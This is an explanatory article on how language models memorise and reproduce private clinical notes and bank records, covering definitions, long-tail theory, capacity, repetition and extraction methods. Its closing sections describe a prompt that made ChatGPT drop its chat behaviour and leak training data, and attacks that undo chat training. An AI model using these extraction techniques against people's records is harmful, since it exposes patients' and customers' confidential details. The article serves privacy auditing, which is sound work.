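# Training language models on private medical and financial records: memorisation, verbatim reproduction and the case for data restrictions

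## Private records, language models and what memorisation means

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on a large collection of documents, after which it can draft a letter, answer a question or summarise a file. Most of what it learns from those documents is general, such as grammar, widely repeated facts and the usual form of a diagnosis. But it can also store a particular passage and later reproduce it word for word, which researchers call memorisation. If the passage came from a patient's notes or a bank customer's messages, anyone who sees the output may learn something about that person that the hospital or bank had a duty to keep confidential.

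The simplest protection is never to train on private records. But hospitals and banks train on them for good reasons, and excluding them may be disproportionate where a model has stored nothing that matters. The central question is when memorisation justifies keeping private records out of training, or restricting who may use a model that has already learned from them.

### What the records hold

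Clinical notes are the part of a medical record that staff write in prose. One widely used set comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital's records form the research database MIMIC-IV, with names and other identifiers removed or replaced. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2.3 million radiology reports. A discharge summary describes one hospital stay: the complaint that brought the patient in, the history of the illness, earlier conditions, what happened on the ward, the examinations and the final diagnoses. Radiology reports are more uniform. A chest X-ray report usually has four parts (indication, comparison, findings, impression) and follows a template, so reports on thousands of patients share much of their wording.

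A structured health record describes the same hospital stay in tables. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, list coded diagnoses (up to 39 on the bill for one stay), laboratory values, prescriptions, vital signs and each dose of medicine that staff scanned at the bedside. They also explain that the discharge summaries omit the social history and discharge instructions because these sections carried a higher risk of identifying someone. A hospital's own working notes still contain them. The tables contain almost no prose, but developers can train a model on them by arranging a patient's codes in chronological order, with markers for the gaps between them, to form a sequence much like a sentence.

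Bank histories are converted in a similar way. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at the digital bank Nubank that uses the amount, date and description of each transaction. The model receives one symbol for money in or out, one for which of 21 bands the amount falls in, and three for the month, day and weekday, followed by the description as ordinary text. This removes the exact amount before training but keeps the description, which can name a clinic or a landlord. *TREASURE* (2025) presents a Visa model trained on about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders. Its data included the merchant, the merchant's city, country and category, and the amount.

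Revolut's dataset is the broadest. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 26 million user records from 111 countries, which combine payments, trading, app navigation and communications. *PRAGMA* describes the data as both fully anonymised and pseudonymised in the same passage, although data-protection law treats the two very differently.

Customer-service messages are the bank records most similar to clinical notes. A customer who writes about a missed loan payment may give an account number, the amount and the reason, which could be a divorce or an illness. PRAGMA's published illustrations show a communication only as an event with fields such as its channel (for example, email), without the text of the message.

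Organisations train on these records because they help predict outcomes such as diagnoses and loan defaults. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) points out that physicians' and nurses' notes contain predictive information that the tables miss. Fine-tuning on inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health raised one general-purpose model's first-choice diagnostic accuracy from 48.6% to 54.8%. Nubank reports a smaller gain, a 1.25% relative improvement in how well its model ranks likely defaulters above other borrowers, but it applies that model to every customer in one of its markets. Revolut's benefits are harder to assess because the bank treats its absolute results as commercially sensitive and publishes only relative improvements.

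### How a record gets into a model

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. During training it sees a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this forecast with the token that really came next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, so that the true token becomes more probable. For a text of n tokens, the quantity to make small is

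L = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)].

A true token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to this penalty, and one that it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula is the same whether the token ends a stock phrase or is a patient's surname. The model can lower the penalty either by learning general patterns in notes or by storing this particular note.

Some bank models are not used to generate text. PRAGMA is trained to fill in hidden tokens in the middle of a customer's history, and the finished model produces a numerical summary of the customer. Nubank's model is trained to predict the next token, but the bank uses it to score people. Word-for-word repetition is a natural risk when a model writes text, but any leak from a model that returns a score would have to take another form.

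Records reach a model's parameters by three routes. The first is pretraining, the initial and largest stage, which for most language models draws heavily on text from the web. This text can include private records without anyone having chosen them. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion image-and-caption pairs from the web, and found credit card and passport numbers and an estimated 136,000 or more images of résumés. They also describe a person who found their own medical records in an earlier set, LAION-5B, and asked for their removal. One of the set's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

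Text collections have the same problem as those image collections. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), which describes a medical model built from public web pages, acknowledges that the pages may include protected health information. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on data that includes web text repeat email addresses and phone numbers verbatim, and that larger models do so more often.

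The second route is continued pretraining, in which developers train a general model further on a large body of specialised text. Me-LLaMA, one of the first models to use clinical notes this way, was trained on 129 billion tokens of medical text, including notes from MIMIC-IV and two related databases. The third route is fine-tuning, a shorter course of training on examples of a task, such as patient records paired with the correct diagnosis. A hospital can decide whether its notes are used in either route, but it has no such control over a record that has already leaked onto the web.

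Typing a record into a chatbot does not change the model's parameters. The text stays in the conversation and perhaps in the provider's logs, so the risk lies in how it is stored and who can access it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examines the health details that people leave in ChatGPT's logs and memory. If the provider later trains on saved conversations, the record does enter the model, by one of the routes above. A model that looks up records in a database and quotes them also keeps the same parameters, and the risk is again in storage and access.

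Anyone measuring memorisation has to rule out the possibility that the model found the answer in a source it could consult. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) describes a test for memorised email addresses and phone numbers from the energy company Enron, using a model that could also consult a library of Wikipedia text. The researchers first searched all 1,801,350 lines of the library's source file and found none of the target details, so a correct answer could not have come from the library.

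### When a passage counts as memorised

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition. A string s is extractable from a model with k tokens of context if some k-token prefix p comes immediately before s in the training data and the model produces s when prompted with p under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same output. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with the right digits, the number is extractable. In the paper's experiments, s is 50 tokens long, about 25 words.

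A match under this definition can occur without memorisation, because some text is easy to guess. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a model trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages correctly, mostly number sequences and common phrases, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had been trained on the passages.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, make that check a requirement. They tested an open model, OLMo 2 32B, on Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and on matched passages from after it. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the old passages and 1.84% of the new ones. It cannot have memorised the new passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation came from predictable text. With 50-token continuations, the figures were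 0.74% and 0.04%. Asking a model to "repeat after me" fails the same test, because the model copies unseen text just as well. Clinical text needs such a baseline more than most text does, because so much of it follows a template.

Their revised definition counts a passage as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than comparable unseen text ever gets and is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. The two criteria give very different results. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by the first criterion, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

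Exact matching also errs in the other direction, by missing passages that a model reproduces almost exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a continuation as near-verbatim if a few token insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the original. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an earlier Llama model's greedy output was slightly off, so the passage failed the standard test. With ordinary random sampling, however, the model produced the exact text about 14% of the time, and either the exact text or one of two close variants 36% of the time.

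### One note, four outputs

An invented clinic note reads, "Ruth Calder, 47, came in on 3 March with weight loss and a persistent cough. HIV test positive. She has asked that her husband not be told." The first sentence is the prefix p, and the rest is the true continuation s.

If someone enters p and the model, decoding greedily, returns s exactly, that is extractable memorisation in Carlini and colleagues' sense. The request about the husband is stronger evidence that the model stored the text than the HIV test is, because a model trained on a lot of medical text might predict the test from the symptoms but could hardly predict the request.

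Suppose the output is "HIV test was positive. She asked that her husband not be told." If each word counts as one token, this is two edits from the original, one insertion and one deletion. An exact-match test scores it as a miss, even though a reader learns all the information in the note.

A model can also disclose a record in different words. If someone asks about Ruth Calder's health, the model might answer that she is living with HIV and hiding it from her spouse. Exact matching would miss this because the answer shares no run of text with the record. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, also score approximate overlap and similarity of meaning, and found up to twice as many potentially memorised passages this way as with exact matching. Some of those passages may not be memorised, since notes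 about two patients with the same illness also resemble each other in meaning.

Finally, a doctor describes an unnamed 47-year-old with weight loss, a cough and a blood result typical of HIV, and the model suggests HIV. This discloses nothing about Calder, because the model would give the same answer if her note had never existed.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, illustrate this distinction with a similar pair of cases. A model that infers tuberculosis from weight loss and a cough is using medical knowledge, but it leaks private information if it infers tuberculosis for a patient with only high blood pressure and knee pain because that patient had the disease in the training data. Real outputs are harder to classify. Their test model, trained on MIMIC-IV's coded records, predicted HIV for a patient with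 a very low count of one type of immune cell, which they accept as sound reasoning. For a 48-year-old with a history of falls, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the futures it generated. They flagged this case as suspicious, but even that is arguable, since heavy drinkers fall more than other people.

The clearest way to settle such a case would be to retrain the model without the patient's records and see whether the answer changes. Carlini and colleagues set aside definitions of memorisation based on this kind of retraining as impractical, because they require training hundreds or thousands of models. Researchers instead compare a model's behaviour on records in its training data with its behaviour on records that were left out.

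### Reading an AUROC

The usual score for such comparisons is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a test scores a random true case above a random false one, counting ties as half. Suppose a test rates how likely each of six records is to have been in the training data. The three that were there score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three that were not score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of one true and one false case. The 0.9 is higher than all three false-case scores, while the 0.6 and the 0.4 are each higher than two. The true case therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

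AUROC can also measure how well a model predicts a patient's conditions. When Tonekaboni and colleagues gave their model only demographic facts such as age and sex, its AUROC for sensitive infectious diseases was 0.548, barely better than chance. With the first 50 codes of the patient's record, it reached 0.742. The rise could come from memorisation or from medical inference, because more codes help with both. A model can also rank patients well without being confident about any one of them. Even with 50 codes, there were only 23 records for which more than 30% of the model's generated futures included such a disease.

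## Why models store individual records

A model can lower its training penalty by storing a patient's note word for word. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that some memorisation also improves predictions, because many new cases resemble only one earlier case. Under classical learning theory, memorisation is a failure, because a model that fits every oddity in its training data should do worse on new data. Feldman pointed out that successful models did not behave this way. Deep-learning classifiers typically matched 95% to 100% of their training labels, including those of mislabelled examples, even when they were right about only 50% to 80% of new cases.

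### Rare cases seen once

Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of groups, a few of them common and many rare (the "long tail"). Suppose a hospital trains a model on 100,000 patients, one of whom has an unusual set of symptoms with an unusual cause. If about one patient in 100,000 has this combination, another will probably arrive before long, and a model that stored the first diagnosis will diagnose the second patient correctly. If the combination occurs once in ten million patients, storing it is useless. The training data look the same in both cases, so no training method can store the useful cases without also storing useless ones.

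For n training examples, Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong),

where τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is a group's share of the population and E is an average over the possible shares. The term α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a group appears exactly once in the data, and the extra α in the numerator is the chance that the next case comes from the same group. So τ₁ is the expected share of a group that appears once, and therefore the extra error from getting that group's one case wrong.

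Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups whose sizes follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common group is a tenth as common as the first. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten possible labels and the model guesses at random on these single examples, it gets 90% of them wrong. Its error rises by 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, above a best possible error of 15%. The added error comes from groups with a share near 1/n. If every group is much more common or much rarer than that, a model can ignore the single examples with almost no increase in error.

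The model has to store only a label here, such as the diagnosis that goes with the symptoms. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model predicts it after training on the example but probably would not have predicted it without that example. A stored diagnosis reveals little without the rest of the note.

### Details irrelevant to the task

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument from labels to whole examples. A note about the only patient in the data with a certain disease might mention a rash, a trip abroad and a pet parrot, any of which might be typical of the disease. If there were several such patients, a model could keep what their notes have in common, but with only one it has to keep everything or risk losing the detail that matters.

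One of their tasks is a simplified form of next-token prediction. Each group has its own hidden string of d random bits. A training example gives the group's identity and the start of its string, cut off at a random point, and the model must later predict the bit that follows some other random point. Any bit may turn out to be the answer, so the model has to hold nearly all of them. For a single group and error-free data, they prove that

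I ≥ ((d + 1)/2) × (1 − h(2ε)).

Here I is the number of bits the model holds about the example, and ε is how far its error rate may exceed the best possible. The function h is the binary entropy, which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, h(0.02) is about 0.14, so the model must hold at least 430 bits of an example that contains about 500 bits on average. When the data contain random errors, an accurate model stores those too.

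This bound applies to the information a model contains and does not show that anyone could extract it. In separate experiments on artificial data, Brown and colleagues attacked small neural networks and simpler classifiers, and recovered on average more than 97% of the bits of examples that appeared only once in training.

### Rare diseases and unusual customers

Both results hold only when a large share of the data comes from groups that appear about once. Rare diseases plausibly meet this condition in one hospital's records, but less so when records from many hospitals are pooled, because each disease then appears more often. In Brown and colleagues' setting, once the number of examples exceeds the number of groups N by a factor of about log N, every group probably appears more than once and memorisation is no longer needed. However, a larger population also includes still rarer diseases,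 which may appear only once even in the pooled records.

Feldman's argument also assumes that the model cannot work out the label from the rest of its data. A general-purpose model has usually trained on textbooks and published case reports before it trains on a hospital's notes, so it may already associate the right symptoms with a disease that appears only once in those notes. Brown and colleagues further assume that groups are independent of each other, which they call a significant simplification for natural language. This also simplifies medicine, where diseases share symptoms, causes and treatments. They expect weaker results to hold without independence, but have not proved this.

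They think a crucial condition for the theorems is that the training algorithm cannot tell useful details from useless ones. People can often tell them apart. Surnames and phone numbers, for example, do not help predict a diagnosis, so the theorems are no reason for a hospital to leave them in the training data.

Unusual bank customers fit the theory less well, because their outcomes depend partly on luck. A borrower with an odd pattern of income may default after an illness, while the next borrower with the same pattern repays. In Feldman's version for unreliable labels, the accuracy lost by not fitting a case shrinks with the margin by which the observed label is more likely to be right than any other. If one default makes it 55% likely that the next such borrower will default, the margin is 0.1, and storing the case improves accuracy by a tenth as much as it would if the label were certain.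 Fraud may fit the theory better, since one instance of a new scheme can be a good guide to the next.

Feldman reports that in later image experiments with Chiyuan Zhang, removing the memorised examples significantly lowered a model's accuracy, which supports the general idea. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that stored rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. But a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), considers it unclear how far the theorems' settings carry over to more typical datasets. The theorems explain why developers who train for accuracy should expect some memorisation, though they do not prove that a useful clinical model has to store patients' notes.

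### How much a model can hold

A model has limited room to store records, even where storing them helps. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the limit using text with no general patterns to learn. The researchers trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string contains 704 bits, and a model can predict it better than chance only if it has stored some of it. As the researchers added strings, the total that a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

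At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters could hold 32.4 billion bits, or about 4 gigabytes. A billion tokens of notes saved as plain text would take up roughly the same space, using the common rule of thumb that a token averages four characters in English. Tokens were shorter in the mixed text and code that Carlini and colleagues used, and a billion of them would take up about 2.5 gigabytes.

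The match is only a rough guide. It applies a figure from models of at most 20 million parameters to one 450 times larger, and the figure depends on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites it alongside an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which came from artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 using random labels. At these lower figures, the 9-billion-parameter model would hold about 2.3 or 0.9 gigabytes. A model also needs to store less than the full text, because much of a clinical note is predictable from the rest. It could therefore hold the distinctive parts of more than a billion tokens, but it needs the same parameters for grammar, medicine and everything else.

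Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text. Once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to rely on general patterns instead of stored passages. With enough text and every duplicate removed, models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen. This is good evidence that a model trained on a huge and varied collection does not store the average passage that occurs only once.

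The capacity estimate is less reassuring for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes. A few million tokens take up perhaps 20 megabytes, while a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes by the same estimate. Developers often reduce this capacity by training only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on drug-safety reports this way and found that larger adapters memorised more, though each increase in size added less.

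### Size, repetition and prompt length

Capacity limits how much a model can store but does not determine which passages it stores. The first systematic measurements date from 2022, when Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on the Pile, the public collection the models had trained on. Because the roughly 500,000 sequences they drew deliberately included many that occurred hundreds of times, the trends in their main results are more informative than the percentages.

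A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages that a model completed word for word by 19 percentage points. The effect was smaller in a simple random sample. Given the first 950 tokens of a 1,000-token sequence, the largest model reproduced the last 50 in 7% of cases and the smallest in 4%. A model that had not trained on the Pile, the dataset used to train the others, did so in 2%.

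Model size is a poor guide to memorisation across different model families. Meta trained its OPT models on a collection that overlapped with the Pile but had fewer duplicates. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful data preparation or the change of data explained the difference.

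The training task also matters. Models that learn to fill in missing tokens, as Revolut's PRAGMA does, may memorise less than those that predict the next token. By Carlini and colleagues' measure, T5-XL, a fill-in model with 3 billion parameters, memorised 3.5% of passages repeated 100 times, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size memorised 53.6%. The two models trained on different data, so the training task may not explain the whole difference.

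Longer prompts extract more stored text. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the repetition-heavy sample after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450, so a test that uses only short prompts can miss passages the model has stored. The effect may vary by language. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2026), in *The Model's Language Matters*, fine-tuned small models on translated medical texts. When they lengthened the prompt from 5 to 25 words, the number of distinct Italian passages they extracted rose from about 8,000 to more than 13,000, while the English count levelled off early and then fell.

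Repetition has the strongest effect. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, without a prompt from the training data, and searched the output for copied text. A sequence that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Most web collections contain many such repeats, so the researchers also compared two models of the same size, one of them trained on deduplicated data (data with repeated passages removed). That model reproduced about one-twentieth as much training text as the other.

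Carlini and colleagues found that deduplicating the training data cut the share of memorised passages from 3.6% to 1.2% among those that originally occurred fewer than 35 times, but did not help with passages repeated more than about 100 times. They suspect the procedure missed some copies.

Training on the same text again also counts as repetition. In Kandpal and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled the amount of copied output, however many copies of a passage the data contained. If that pattern held, a model trained on a set of notes for eight passes would reproduce them about 27 times as often as after one pass. Developers often make many passes when they fine-tune on a small collection.

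### Near-copies, dilution and timing

Deduplication usually looks for identical passages, typically of 50 tokens or more, but many repeats in medical records are near-copies, such as a note that staff copy forward to the next visit with a new date or dose. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether such near-copies reinforce each other. They wrote 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens, inserted ten versions of each into one of 100 books, and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books. They measured how well a test could distinguish these passages from similar ones that the model had not been trained on.

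| What the model trained on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten versions, 32 tokens replaced in each | 0.68 |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens replaced in each | 0.87 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |

Changing 4 tokens in 100 made almost no difference to memorisation, although it can be enough for deduplication to miss the copies. The AUROC is evidence only that the model retained a trace of a passage, not that it can reproduce it. Still, a hospital that removes only exact duplicates from its notes may not have dealt with repetition.

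Passages that repeat naturally in training data also tend to be simpler or more formulaic, which makes the effect of repetition hard to isolate. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inserting passages into the training data and randomly assigning the number of copies, from 0 to 256. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The larger models memorised passages after fewer copies. For a given number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion, so a record is safer in a larger collection if it is repeated no more often.

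The order of training also affected memorisation. When Wei and colleagues planted all the copies in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. When they planted them all in the last quarter, it memorised more than when the copies were spread throughout. They recommend diluting sensitive text in a large collection and placing it early. Hospitals that adapt an existing model do the opposite, training it on a small collection of notes at the end. The timing experiments covered only the initial training of 1-billion-parameter models, so the size of the effect in fine-tuning may differ.

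Some of the planted passages were short artificial biographies. When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion training tokens, someone who already knew most of it could get a missing detail from the 8-billion-parameter model with nearly 100% accuracy. Someone who knew only the name did much worse. At high numbers of copies, however, someone who knew only the name could recover more from a model trained on paraphrases than from one trained on identical copies. A patient's history resembles the paraphrases more than the identical copies, because different doctors restate it in successive letters.

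### Memorisation before overfitting

Developers usually guard against overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. They measure the model's average prediction error on records kept out of training, and stop training when it no longer falls. This is a weak safeguard for individual records, because an average doesn't show whether the model has memorised a particular one.

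Feldman shows that the average amount of label memorisation equals the expected gap in accuracy between training data and new data. If a model trained on 100,000 records has completely memorised 500 labels and none of the others, the gap is half a percentage point, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. Performance on new records can keep improving as the model learns general patterns, and if the long-tail argument is right, the memorised cases contribute to that improvement.

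Mishra and colleagues compared models that had trained on a medical text with models that had not, and found that memorisation was uneven across texts. Most texts scored close to zero, but about 5% to 8% of the English and Italian ones showed measurable memorisation. A few French texts scored far above the rest, even though the typical French score was low. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on German hospital records became much more confident about the names in them, even with early stopping.

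The hospital data also complicate the findings on repetition. The number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training adjustment about ten times larger. The experiments with planted text still hold, because random assignment evens out other differences between passages, whereas names in real notes also differ in the words around them and in how useful they are for the task. The 24% also comes from fitting a straight line, while Carlini and colleagues and Kandpal and colleagues both found that the effect of repetition is curved. Even so, a hospital has to test the trained model to identify the patients most at risk, because counting how often their names occur is not enough.

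## How stored text is recovered from a model

Testers check a model for stored records by trying to extract them, and the result depends on what the testers already have. A hospital that audits its own model has every note in full, so it can enter the first lines of each one, ask for the rest and compare the output with the real text. An outsider with part of a document, such as the opening of a referral letter, can make the same request. An outsider with nothing can only have the model generate text and look for real records in the output.

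### Searching without a prefix

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues developed a method for recovering training text without already having any of it. They tested it on GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, two-thirds with no prompt and the rest starting from 5 to 10 tokens taken from other web pages.

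Most of this output is new text, so the next step is to rank the samples by how likely they are to be copies. The simplest score is perplexity, exp(L/n), where L is the training penalty defined earlier and n is the number of tokens. A low perplexity means the model gave the sample's tokens high probabilities. This score worked badly, as only 9 of 100 high-ranking samples from one unprompted batch contained memorised text. Many of the others were repetitive strings such as "I love you. I love you", which also have low perplexity.

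Comparison with a reference model removes many of these false alarms. Suppose the model gives each token of a passage a probability of 0.8, so that L/n is about 0.22. If a second model also gives about 0.8, the passage is easy to predict. If the second model gives only 0.05, its L/n is about 3.0, and the first model has probably stored the passage. The reference can be a smaller model or even a file-compression program, because repetitive text also compresses well. With the compression program as the reference, hits per 100 samples rose from 9 to 59 in that unprompted batch and from 39 to 67 for samples that began with web text.

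Across all their methods, the researchers checked 1,800 samples and found 604 distinct memorised passages. Most were texts such as news stories, error logs, licences and forum posts. But 46 passages that were not news stories contained individuals' names, and 32 passages contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. One passage contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The 604 passages amount to 0.1% of the 600,000 samples GPT-2 generated. This is a loose lower bound on the share containing memorised text, because nobody checked the remaining samples.

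### Telling a real record from an invented one

Carlini and colleagues confirmed that outputs were memorised by searching the web and then asking OpenAI to check the training data, but someone looking for hospital notes could do neither. Even with the best ranking method, a third of the outputs picked as memorised were not, and a model trained on hospital notes can write a convincing one about a patient who does not exist. A model can also combine real details wrongly, as GPT-2 did when it reproduced a news report of a real 2013 murder but attributed the crime to one of the victims of a 2016 nightclub shooting.

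Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, point out that an attacker can often verify a phone number or credit card number by other means. There is no similarly quick way to check a diagnosis, although someone who knows the patient may recognise enough of a recovered medical note to believe the rest.

Researchers who have a model's training data can automatically check whether its output appears there. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) did this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and searched the models' public training sets for matches of at least 50 tokens. A billion tokens of output from each model contained between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token strings from its training data.

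In the same study, GPT-Neo 6B correctly completed 5,010 of the passages examined when it was given the true prefix. Just over a third of these (1,799) also appeared in several hundred billion tokens that the model generated without the prefix. Someone without the prefixes would therefore have missed most of the text known to be stored, even after generating that much output. The prefix test missed some text too, since another 618 passages appeared only in the freely generated output.

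### Why one attempt is not enough

Chatbots usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. Suppose the rest of a patient's note is 30 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole string is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042, so it appears in about 4% of samples. Someone who tries once will probably see something else and may conclude that the model has not stored the note. The number of attempts n needed for a chance p of seeing it at least once is

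n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q),

where q is the probability of the string. With q = 0.042 and p = 0.95, n is about 70. Greedy decoding returns the note at once, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most probable.

But greedy decoding can also miss stored text, as it did with the passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Suppose that at one of the 30 positions the correct token has a probability of only 0.4, while a wrong one has 0.5. Greedy decoding takes the wrong token however often the tester repeats the query. Random sampling still produces the exact text in about 1.9% of attempts, so 158 attempts give a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

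Hayes and colleagues compared the greedy test with random sampling on 10,000 Enron emails from the models' training data. The greedy test recovered 1.3% of the emails from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, while unlimited random sampling would recover up to 9.04%. For a model with 12 billion parameters, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. As a check, they tested the smaller model on emails it had not been trained on and recovered far fewer, but the comparison is imperfect because those emails came from a spam collection and the Enron emails are business correspondence.

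A greedy test can also overstate the risk from someone with few attempts. For the smaller model, an attacker would need more than 17 random samples per email to match the greedy rate with a 50% chance of recovering each email. Capping repeated queries would therefore help if users cannot switch to greedy decoding.

An auditor who has the notes and access to the model's token probabilities can calculate q exactly in one pass over the true text, without drawing all these samples. Near-copies are harder to count because a passage has a vast number of slight variants. Cooper and colleagues therefore follow only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. This gives a lower bound on the chance of a near-copy with about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, whereas reliable random sampling could take 100,000. On Wikipedia text, this method raised the share of passages that counted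 as extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages with no chance of appearing exactly had more than an 85% chance of appearing with a few tokens changed.

A failed attempt to recover a text is weak evidence that the model has not stored it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes this point and cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. Cooper and colleagues calculate that some memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to recover.

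### Whole books from open models

The longest passages recovered so far come from published books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and used the first half of each window as the prefix. They counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the second half exactly.

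In a collection that included George Orwell's *1984*, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages, but by the same test it had memorised essentially all of *1984*. The researchers also recovered a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the model by giving it only the first few words of the first chapter. They recovered less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel in the collection, from each model they tested. A hospital's audit therefore needs to report its worst cases as well as the average.

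Longer prefixes helped only up to a point, and parts of most books never appeared in the output. When the researchers ran the same procedure on books published after the Llama models were trained, they recovered only copyright notices and well-known quotations, so chance does not explain the results.

### What chat training and filters hide

After a language model's initial training, developers train it to hold a conversation and refuse some requests. This makes stored text harder to find, because a chatbot tends to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT ordinary prompts in 2023, only 0.02% of its output tokens were part of 50-token sequences that also appeared in a 9-terabyte collection of web text. For a related model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation, the figure was about 0.85%.

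The researchers then found an unusual prompt that made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style, and the rate at which it reproduced training text rose about 150-fold. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. They examined 15,000 outputs for personal details, and 16.9% contained real ones from the web text. When an output appeared to contain such details, they were real 85.8% of the time.

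To see what an ordinary prefix test would have found, the researchers took the 1,000 longest recovered passages and gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them exactly and its sibling model completed 75%, so chat training had hidden the text without removing it. A hospital that tests only its finished chatbot could miss most of what the model has stored, so it should also test the version from before chat training.

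The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. Their prompt worked only on that model, but *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports two attacks that undo chat training and recover thousands of training examples.

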